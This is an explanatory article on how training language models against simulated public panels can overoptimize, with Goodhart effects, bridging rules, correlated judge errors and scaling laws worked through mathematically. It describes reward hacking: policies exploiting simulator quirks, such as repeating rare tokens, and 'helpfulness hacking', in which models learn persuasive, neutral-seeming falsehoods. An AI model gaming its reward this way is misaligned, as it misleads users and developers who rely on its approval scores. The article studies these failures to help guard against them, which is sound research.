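# Overoptimizing AI models against simulated public panels

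## What a simulated public panel is and how it becomes a training reward

A simulated public panel is a group of AI models that predict how members of a real population would judge a piece of text. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are interested in these panels because users ask chatbots ethical and political questions on which the public disagrees. A developer can ask citizens which answers they find acceptable, but citizens can read only a small share of what a model writes. A simulated panel can score every answer, and the developer can then use the scores to train the model.

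The main technical worry about this arrangement is overoptimization. Training for high scores will produce answers that real people would approve of, but it may also produce answers that score well only because the simulation mispredicts people's reactions. Past some point, further training may raise predicted public approval while the approval real people would give stalls or falls.

A public panel is a representative group of real people who judge a model's answers. A simulated panelist is a model that predicts how one person, or one kind of person, would judge an answer. The panel simulator consists of all the simulated panelists plus the rule that combines their verdicts into one score, called the answer's simulated approval. An answer's real approval is the score the real panel would give it. The policy is the language model being trained, or the model whose outputs a developer selects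 from.

### Why developers turn to real panels, and why the judgments run out

Developers can check a model's arithmetic against an answer key and its code against tests, but there is no answer key for questions such as whether a country should introduce conscription. For these questions, they usually rely on human preferences instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the language model.

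The result depends on whose preferences are collected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes RLHF as alignment to the preferences of a group of annotators, which introduces bias when that group over-represents certain demographics. It also cites a 2023 finding that language models' default answers were closer to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries than to opinion elsewhere. Representative panels address this bias by changing who is asked, and the same paper mentions a study with representative samples from five countries, totaling 15,000 people. Collective Constitutional AI instead asked the public for the written principles used to train a model. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on standard benchmarks.

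Preference datasets, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes them, record which response people prefer from a given set of alternatives. Even a dataset built from fifteen thousand people therefore lacks judgments of the new answers a model keeps writing during training. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, describes a model trained to write consensus statements that keep their meaning when someone plants hostile instructions in the input. Training took 4,500 update steps, with six candidate texts per prompt. If every step used one new prompt, the model wrote 27,000 texts.

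Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference judgment costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that an AI judgment costs less than a cent. At about $1 each, one human judgment on each of the 27,000 texts would cost about $27,000, which many developers could afford. If a panel of 1,000 people judged every text, it would cost $27 million, and training would have to wait for them at each step. The same number of simulated judgments would cost less than $270,000.

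### Two ways to build a simulated panelist

The quicker method, which needs no training, is to give a general-purpose language model a persona (a short description of a person) and ask for that person's verdict. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) takes its personas from the records of a South Korean public deliberation on two nuclear reactors. Each profile lists age, sex, province, occupation, party and the person's answer in the first survey wave. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) notes that such "silicon samples" can produce plausible replies to questions the real people were never asked, an ability that training requires.

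A profile carries little information about a person. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites research in which demographic features alone were not enough to predict individual annotators, and argues that a subgroup's average judgment is fundamentally easier to predict. But averages can hide disagreement, since a subgroup split evenly between enthusiasm and disgust has the same average as one whose members do not much care. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares prompted judges with the whole distribution of a group's labels.

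The slower method trains a model on the past judgments of known participants. Its basic component is the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

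Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps the participants apart. Its method learns a small number $K$ of scoring functions $V_1, \dots, V_K$ that all participants share, and for each participant $n$ a set of weights that add up to one:

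$$R_n(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{n,k} V_k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. One function might happen to track caution and another directness, and two participants then differ only in how much weight they give each function. Modeling a person with a short record of judgments therefore requires fitting only $K$ weights instead of a whole model. But a mistake in a shared function affects every simulated panelist who gives that function weight.

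Some designs fall between prompting and training. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) prompts a language model to imitate one evaluator, using up to eight of that evaluator's earlier judgments as examples. *PLURAL* (2026) starts from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. A language model turns each person's answers into a realistic scenario with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The respondents did not choose between those responses themselves, so a panelist trained on the dataset learns partly from the language model's guesses about what their survey answers imply.

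Some automated judges of political text apply a rubric instead of simulating a panelist. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a judge model that places each answer on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the midpoint earns the highest reward. The researchers wrote the rubric. Unlike a panel simulator, such a judge makes no prediction about a population that a survey could prove wrong, though it can misapply its rubric.

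### One answer on its way through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks whether the country should have mandatory national military service, an example from *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The policy writes four answers. The panel simulator has 100 panelists, 60 representing supporters of national service and 40 representing opponents. Each panelist predicts the probability that the person it represents would approve of an answer. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity, panelists on the same side make the same predictions.

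| Answer | Supporters (60) | Opponents (40) | Mean of all 100 | Majority approves | Score in the less favourable camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for service | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Sets out both cases | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Evades the question | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No | 0.40 |
| Argues against service | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.44 | No | 0.10 |

The three right-hand columns show three aggregation rules, and the best answer depends on which rule is used. The one-sided case for service has the highest mean because supporters are numerous and keen. Under a majority vote, the first two answers tie. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses a similar all-or-nothing reward as one of its signals, with 1 for a statement that matches the majority and 0 for any other. The last rule counts only the response of the less favourable camp, and the answer that sets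 out both cases scores highest.

Rules that favour agreement across opposed groups go by the name of bridging. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a more refined one as a training reward. They take it from Community Notes, the system in which users of the platform X write and rate corrections to posts. It models the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

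$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The term $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the generosity of this particular rater. The product $f_u \cdot f_n$ captures the fit between the rater's viewpoint and the slant of the note. What remains is $i_n$, the appeal of the note after the formula has accounted for partisan sympathy, and this number is the note's score. In the proposal, a reward model predicts the ratings of diverse types of user, the formula converts the predictions into an expected $i_n$, and the language model trains on that. Li and colleagues call the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a system that learns from citations and involves no public panel.)

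A developer can also train a model to combine the judges' scores. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) does this with prompted personas in place of human annotators. Whatever the rule for combining scores, one number per answer leaves out a lot, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that methods with a single scalar reward risk oversimplifying real differences of opinion.

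Once each answer has a score, the simplest use of it is best-of-n selection: the policy writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, by adjusting the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring answers less so. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

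$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. When the reward is the mean score, the case for service in the table receives about +1.09 and the evasive answer −1.19. When the reward is the score of the less favourable camp, the case for service drops to −0.65 and the evasive answer rises to +0.39. Training then encourages evasion, although neither camp approves of it, because the two partisan answers in the group scored worse. Li and colleagues warn of a similar result from a naive version of their own method, in which a model that only maximizes the predicted bridging score would quickly settle on a safe, bland style.

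The remaining piece is a measure of how far all this has moved the policy. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

To estimate KL divergence, one samples answers from the current policy and averages the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is now than at the start. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes about 2.3 to the average. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Developers usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. KL divergence is also the usual measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far training or selection has moved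 the policy. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further than best-of-n selection does. A simulator that picks well among 16 answers may therefore still fail as a training reward.

Simulated people also have a proposed use outside training. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation-augmented generation, in which a model consults simulated individuals while it answers a question, without any training on their verdicts.

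### Simulator error and panel error

One way simulated approval can mislead training is through simulator error, the difference between an answer's simulated and real approval. Lambert describes an extreme case from ordinary reward models, where a policy learns to repeat rare tokens (word fragments that seldom occur in normal text) because a quirk of the reward model's training makes the repetition score higher. A real panel would immediately reject such an answer.

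Panel error is real approval that the panelists would withdraw if they knew the relevant facts. Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking", where a model trained for high ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive, seemingly neutral and false. The simulator may be perfectly accurate in predicting that people will approve of these notes.

A developer can tell simulator error from panel error by showing the answer to the real panel. If the simulator is wrong, its prediction will differ from the panel's verdict, and the new verdicts can help correct it. When the panelists themselves are mistaken, an accurate simulator predicts their mistake, and more verdicts of the same kind only confirm it. The panelists need better information. Li and colleagues suggest AI tools that check a note's sources, or a debate in which one AI system attacks the note and another defends it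 while the human rater decides. A panelist who knows all the facts about conscription and still opposes it is disagreeing about values, not making an error, and a good simulator should reproduce that opposition.

Both errors can occur in one answer, but simulation adds only the first. It also changes the kind of mistakes in the training signal. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of updates, but a consistent bias in the simulator pushes them all in the same direction.

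## Theory: why optimization selects for the simulator's errors

Suppose two answers have the same real approval, but the simulator overrates one and underrates the other. Selection by simulated approval picks the overrated answer. Over thousands of such choices, the policy drifts toward whatever the simulator overrates, even if the simulator's errors average to zero across all answers. The amount of harm depends on how the errors are distributed and how many simulated panelists share them.

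### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. An answer with very high simulated approval probably has high real approval, but its score is probably also inflated by error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

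An extremal effect occurs when selection pushes into a region where the relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. If the panel's data contains answers with up to three caveats, and each additional caveat raised approval, a simulator that has learned this trend will give top marks to an answer with fifteen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning.

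Causal effects arise when a feature correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that contain no more information. Adversarial effects arise when another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might stop holding once models could.

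### A simple case in which real approval keeps rising

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let an answer's simulated approval $S$ be its real approval $A$ plus an error $E$:

$$S = A + E$$

Assume that $A$ and $E$ are independent and that both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit is then one standard deviation of real approval. For this case, Gao and colleagues give the expected real approval of an answer whose simulated approval is $s$:

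$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(A)}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so on average half of a high score is real and half is error. The developer now applies best-of-$n$ selection. The highest of $n$ draws from a standard Gaussian averages 1.77 for $n = 16$, 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.24 for $n = 1{,}000$. Since $S$ has variance 2, the winner's average simulated approval is $\sqrt{2}$ times these values.

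| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Simulated approval of the winner | Real approval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The KL column uses the standard formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence and shows cases where the exact value levels off. This can happen when a policy has only a few distinct answers to a prompt, because extra draws then produce no new answers.

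The gap between simulated and real approval nearly doubles over the table, and a developer who believed the simulator would overestimate the winning answer's approval by a factor of two. But real approval still rises at every step. Selecting among 1,000 answers with this poor simulator gives a better result than selecting among 16 with a perfect one (2.29 against 1.77). Independent Gaussian error reduces the gains from optimization but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues observed true scores falling in their experiments, so they concluded that the decline had another cause, most likely extremal effects.

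### What makes real approval fall

With a small change to the example, real approval eventually falls as the number of candidates grows. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a stock phrase that the simulator scores above everything else but real people dislike, so that the answer's real approval is −2. An answer with the phrase is selected whenever one is among the candidates, which happens in 1.6% of selections from 16 answers, 9.5% from 100 and 63% from 1,000. Average real approval is 1.20 with 16 candidates, 1.41 with 100 and −0.42 with 1,000.

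Before selection, the phrase was too rare to matter. Its exposure, which is how often the policy writes it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly rewards it, was at most one in a thousand. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls the process amplification and points out that the optimizer doesn't need to represent the judge's weakness, because keeping the high scorers is sufficient.

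Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze the general case of rare, extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values beyond $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Their central theorem concerns a policy that leaves nearly all of its behavior unchanged and makes answers with an error above $t$ just common enough to have probability $c/t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least roughly $c$ to the average score, and it costs a KL divergence of about

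$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\Pr(E > t)}$$

Take $c = 1$ and a heavy tail in which $\Pr(E > t) = t^{-3}$. With $t = 100$, the policy raises the probability of the extreme answers from one in a million to one in a hundred, for a KL penalty of about 0.09. With $t = 1{,}000$ the penalty is 0.014, and it shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows, while the gain in score stays at least as large. Under a light, exponential tail, the penalties at the same two values of $t$ are about 0.95 and 0.99. A KL penalty therefore restrains the exploitation of light-tailed errors but offers no protection against heavy-tailed ones. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while real approval stays where it began, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of real approval, loosening the penalty raises real approval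 without limit, provided that real approval has no upper bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal determines the effect of over-optimizing. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

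Kwa and colleagues tested whether learned rewards have heavy tails by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models and, for the larger one, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for sequences that would fool the larger model. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 units and reward by only 0.026. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

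For a panel simulator, whether the catastrophic case can occur depends partly on the aggregation rule. An average of approval probabilities always lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The bridging score from Community Notes is unbounded. Bounds do not protect against the stock phrase, though, because it only has to score slightly higher than the best honest answer.

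Light-tailed errors can also make real approval fall if their size depends on real approval. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, real approval again follows a standard Gaussian. The simulator scores answers perfectly except for those within one standard deviation of the average, where it makes unbiased Gaussian errors with variance 4. If the developer accepts answers with simulated approval above 1, their real approval averages about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers this average to 0.57, and raising it to 3 lowers the average to 0.34. With a perfect simulator, the average would have risen from 1.53 to 3.28 over the same thresholds. Real approval falls because, at the highest scores, mediocre answers with lucky errors outnumber excellent ones. A simulated panel could have this weakness if its panelists recognize excellent answers reliably but guess when an answer is bland. Kwa and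 colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and true value explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall even though open reward models look light-tailed.

An answer that the simulator overrates can do harm even if it never gets the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad answer if that answer scores above the policy's current average but below the best answer. For example, an evasive reply about conscription could stall training this way if the simulator rates it as tolerable but citizens would find it useless.

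### Why a larger simulated panel does not remove shared error

Simulated panelists are cheap, so a developer might try to average the errors away with more of them. Suppose each panelist's error on an answer is the sum of a part common to all panelists, with variance $s$, and an individual part, with variance $u$. If the individual parts are independent, the mean error of $m$ panelists has variance

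$$\text{Var}(\bar{E}) = s + \frac{u}{m}$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $u = 2$, the variance is 0.7 with ten panelists and 0.502 with a thousand. Expanding the panel to a million would remove only about 0.002 more. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 candidate answers, the winner's real approval would be 2.49 with ten panelists and 2.64 with a thousand. No larger panel could raise it above 2.65, whereas it would be 3.24 with an error-free simulator.

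An error shared by all the simulated panelists matters only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. If every panelist scores every answer ten points too high, the ranking stays the same, and GRPO removes the extra points when it subtracts the group's average score. But if the panelists all overrate polite phrasing, polite answers gain an advantage over others, which training can exploit.

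Researchers have measured how much error language models share when they act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labeled. If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is $\rho$, then $k$ judges carry as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

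independent ones. Kohli found $\rho = 0.39$, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18. More judges with the same correlation could not exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have managed fewer than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. At that correlation, the ten are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. This is close to the invented example above, in which the shared part makes up a fifth of each panelist's error variance. Errors were more correlated among three more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right in 91 to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

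Varying the prompt reduces shared errors less than varying the model does. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label products for online shops, 21 judge configurations gave about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between configurations from one model family and at 0.34 across families. A persona is a kind of prompt, and many simulated panels run all their personas on one model. If the personas' errors also correlated at 0.53, a panel of any size would give no more information than 1.9 independent panelists. This is an extrapolation, because the judges in *SynthAVE* were looking for a correct answer, not imitating different people.

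Direct evidence from simulated surveys shows that a large panel is not necessarily an accurate one. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), about 8,000 personas on each of two models answered questions about the use of digital services. Their answers missed the survey results by 14 to 19 percentage points on average, whereas a random sample of 8,000 real people would typically miss the true percentage by about half a point. The errors also differed by model, with Gemini exaggerating differences between age groups and the Korean model EXAONE tending to agree. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers an explanation. Models prompted with a persona give answers much closer to what one would expect from the profile than real people with that profile do, which would make all the personas on a model too typical at once.

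### How majority and cross-group rules change which errors pay

When the reward is the panelists' mean predicted approval, an error in an answer's favor raises the reward in proportion to its size and to the number of panelists it affects. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 if a majority approves and 0 otherwise, and that a panelist counts as approving when the predicted probability is above 0.50. If 46 of 100 simulated panelists approve of an answer with probability 0.70 and the other 54 with probability 0.48, the answer fails. If a turn of phrase wrongly adds 0.03 to the predictions for five of the 54, the answer passes by 51 to 49. The mean rises by only 0.0015, but the reward goes from 0 to 1. An error of 0.30 for ten panelists who already approved would have raised the mean by 0.03 without changing the vote. A majority rule therefore rewards small errors about undecided panelists but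 gives no incentive to exploit large errors about committed ones.

A cross-group rule counts only the less favorable camp, so errors about that camp can raise the score most. In the conscription example, opponents of national service were 40 of the 100 panelists. If the simulator overrates their approval of a one-sided case for service by 0.10, the panel's mean rises by 0.04, but the cross-group score rises by the full 0.10. The less favorable camp may also be one the simulator predicts poorly. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 individual survey answers from the United States. Detailed personas brought no clear overall improvement, and the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented subgroups.

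Once both simulated camps rate an answer equally, a further error raises its score only if the simulator overrates the answer for both camps. In the bridging formula from Community Notes, the viewpoint term likewise absorbs most of a partisan error. An error shared by every simulated panelist is indistinguishable from real agreement, so it counts in full. Cross-group rules therefore filter out partisan errors but concentrate the reward on shared ones, such as overrating bland, balanced-sounding text.

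Changing the rule for combining votes can correct only some of the error when judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that established methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an ideal panel of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that the best way to filter verdicts depends on whether errors are common to most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. Concentrated errors could even lower the measured correlation while making the majority less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose the rule, and for a panel simulator those labels would have to come from the real panel. On each of eight datasets of factual claims, this procedure led to plain majority voting.

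### How much optimization a panel's data can support

A simulator trained on few real judgments has larger errors, so the safe amount of optimization should depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that connects the two. In their model, each possible answer has a true score, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The dataset consists of $M$ comparisons, each recording which of two answers a judge prefers, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the scores nor the future prompts. A base policy picks answers without any knowledge of the scores. An informed policy uses the dataset, and its KL divergence from the base policy may not exceed a budget $K$. Its gain $\Delta$, the improvement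 in average true score over the base policy, then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A larger budget lets the policy use more of the information in the data, but only until it has used all of it.

The proof handles the budget and the data separately. For the budget, a standard inequality from information theory gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the data, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The dataset carries no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside it gains nothing on average. Of the answers in the dataset, at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of about that many Gaussian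 draws, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of at most about $e^K$ relevant answers and returns the highest-ranked one. For large budgets and datasets, its gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit. The result also holds for noisy judges who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, although the guaranteed gain shrinks with the noise when data are scarce.

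Suppose one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, so $p = 0.01$. With 1,000 comparisons, $2pM$ is 20 and the data limit is about $2.47\sigma$. With 10,000 comparisons the limit is about $3.26\sigma$, so ten times as many judgments raise it by about a third. At 1,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond $\log 21 \approx 3.04$ no longer raises the limit. By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 56 answers uses that budget. At 10,000 comparisons, it takes about 545 answers to reach the corresponding budget. The theorem concerns the best achievable gain and does not predict that real approval falls beyond this point, but there is no more information about the judges for further optimization to use.

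In the accompanying experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. They then applied the proxies to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, increased the optimization pressure step by step, and recorded the highest average score from the large model. They did this both with best-of-n selection and with a reweighting of the answers that approximates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

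The peak score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theorem predicts. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-n selection, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the data are insufficient to distinguish the two logarithmic curves for the smallest proxies. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3% for the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter proxies. The experiment provides good evidence that returns to additional comparisons diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It used no human judgments and did not train a policy.

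### Whether simulated judgments count as data

A developer with 1,000 real comparisons could have the simulator label 9,000 more pairs and set the KL budget as if $M$ were 10,000. Aouad and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their proof suggests a reason not to do it. Their limit holds for any policy computed from the real dataset, however the data is processed. If the simulator is trained only on the 1,000 real comparisons, its labels are just another way of processing them. On the theorem's assumptions, the limit therefore stays at $2.47\sigma$ instead of rising to $3.26\sigma$. The extra labels may still help a reward model extract more from the real comparisons, which would bring the policy closer to the $2.47\sigma$ limit.

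The theorem leaves out what a simulator's underlying language model has already learned about people's opinions from its training text. That knowledge could be worth many real comparisons, but asking the same model for more verdicts does not add to it. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to measure it. In the paper's example, 40% of real people and 60% of simulated people answer yes to a question. With more than about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval around the simulated figure becomes too narrow to include the real one. The method uses questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers that still gives reliable intervals, and treats that number as the model's effective human sample size. The study of Korean personas estimated a related quantity. Personas corrected with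 real data improved on real responses alone only when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real responses. That range comes from survey questions about digital services and may not hold for judgments of political answers.

### Assumptions that real panels break

Real panels differ from these models in several ways, which do not all shift the results in the same direction. The theorem treats the scores of different answers as independent, but people who approve of one balanced answer about conscription will probably approve of a similar one. The simulator can therefore learn from a real comparison about answers that nobody has judged, so the true limit may be higher. However, it can also extend a mistake about one answer to similar answers.

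Real approval is not Gaussian either. It is a share of the panel, so it cannot exceed 100%, and the gains must eventually level off however much data there is. The true scores in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues were also somewhat skewed, but the predicted curve still fitted, which suggests that the shape of the distribution matters less than the other assumptions.

The theorem's assumption that judges err independently from one comparison to the next is harder to defend. Under that assumption, additional labels gradually reveal the true ranking, but panelists who have all heard the same false claim err together. Giving each answer a single true score also requires the developer to have chosen a rule for combining the panelists' judgments. A simulator trained to predict the mean judgment can do so with small errors while making large errors about the group that views an answer less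 favorably.

Finally, the theorem requires that whoever picks the pairs has no information about the scores. A developer who returns to the panel during training would deliberately break this requirement by asking about the answers that the current policy favors and the simulator rates most highly. Judgments of those answers could be more useful than judgments of randomly chosen answers, because they show the simulator's errors where training is exploiting them. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive data collection to future work.

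## Experiments in which the true score is known

To find out when real approval starts to fall, a developer would have to ask people about new answers at many points during training. The differences between neighboring points are often small, so each point would need many judgments. Researchers usually avoid this expense by replacing the people with a strong model, the "gold" scorer, and treating its scores as the truth. The gold scorer labels a set of answers, and a weaker model, the proxy, learns to predict the labels. The researchers then optimize a policy against the proxy and have the gold scorer rate the results along the way, so they can see any overoptimization.

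In a public panel, the gold score corresponds to real approval and the proxy to the panel simulator, so the gap between them is simulator error. This design has no counterpart to panel error, because the gold scores are correct by definition.

### How far optimization can go before the gold score falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scorer. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the main policy had 1.2 billion.

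The researchers measured how far the policy had moved as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the gold score set to zero at the start, its course under best-of-n selection followed the formula

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

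In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises with distance, and $\beta$ how strongly further movement reduces the gain. Their values depend on the proxy's size and training data. The second formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

The best stopping point is the peak of the gold score curve, where the slope is zero. Under best-of-n selection, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gold score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

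In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The developer would have to choose among about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can overoptimize this far without sampling so many answers for each prompt, because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced.

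Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for selections from up to 1,000 answers. It then accurately predicted the gold scores for selections from up to 60,000. This makes the formula more credible than a curve fitted after all the results were in, although the test used the same models and the same kind of prompts.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal effects, so they interpret its decline as a sign that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

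More data also raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold scorer's preferences hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times did not help. Aouad and colleagues point out that the paper gives no explicit law for the amount of data, which their own theorem addresses. The 2,000 threshold comes from GPT-3-generation models, and a simulator built on a current language model may need fewer comparisons.

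In a comparison of only two policy sizes, size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it was better to begin with. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

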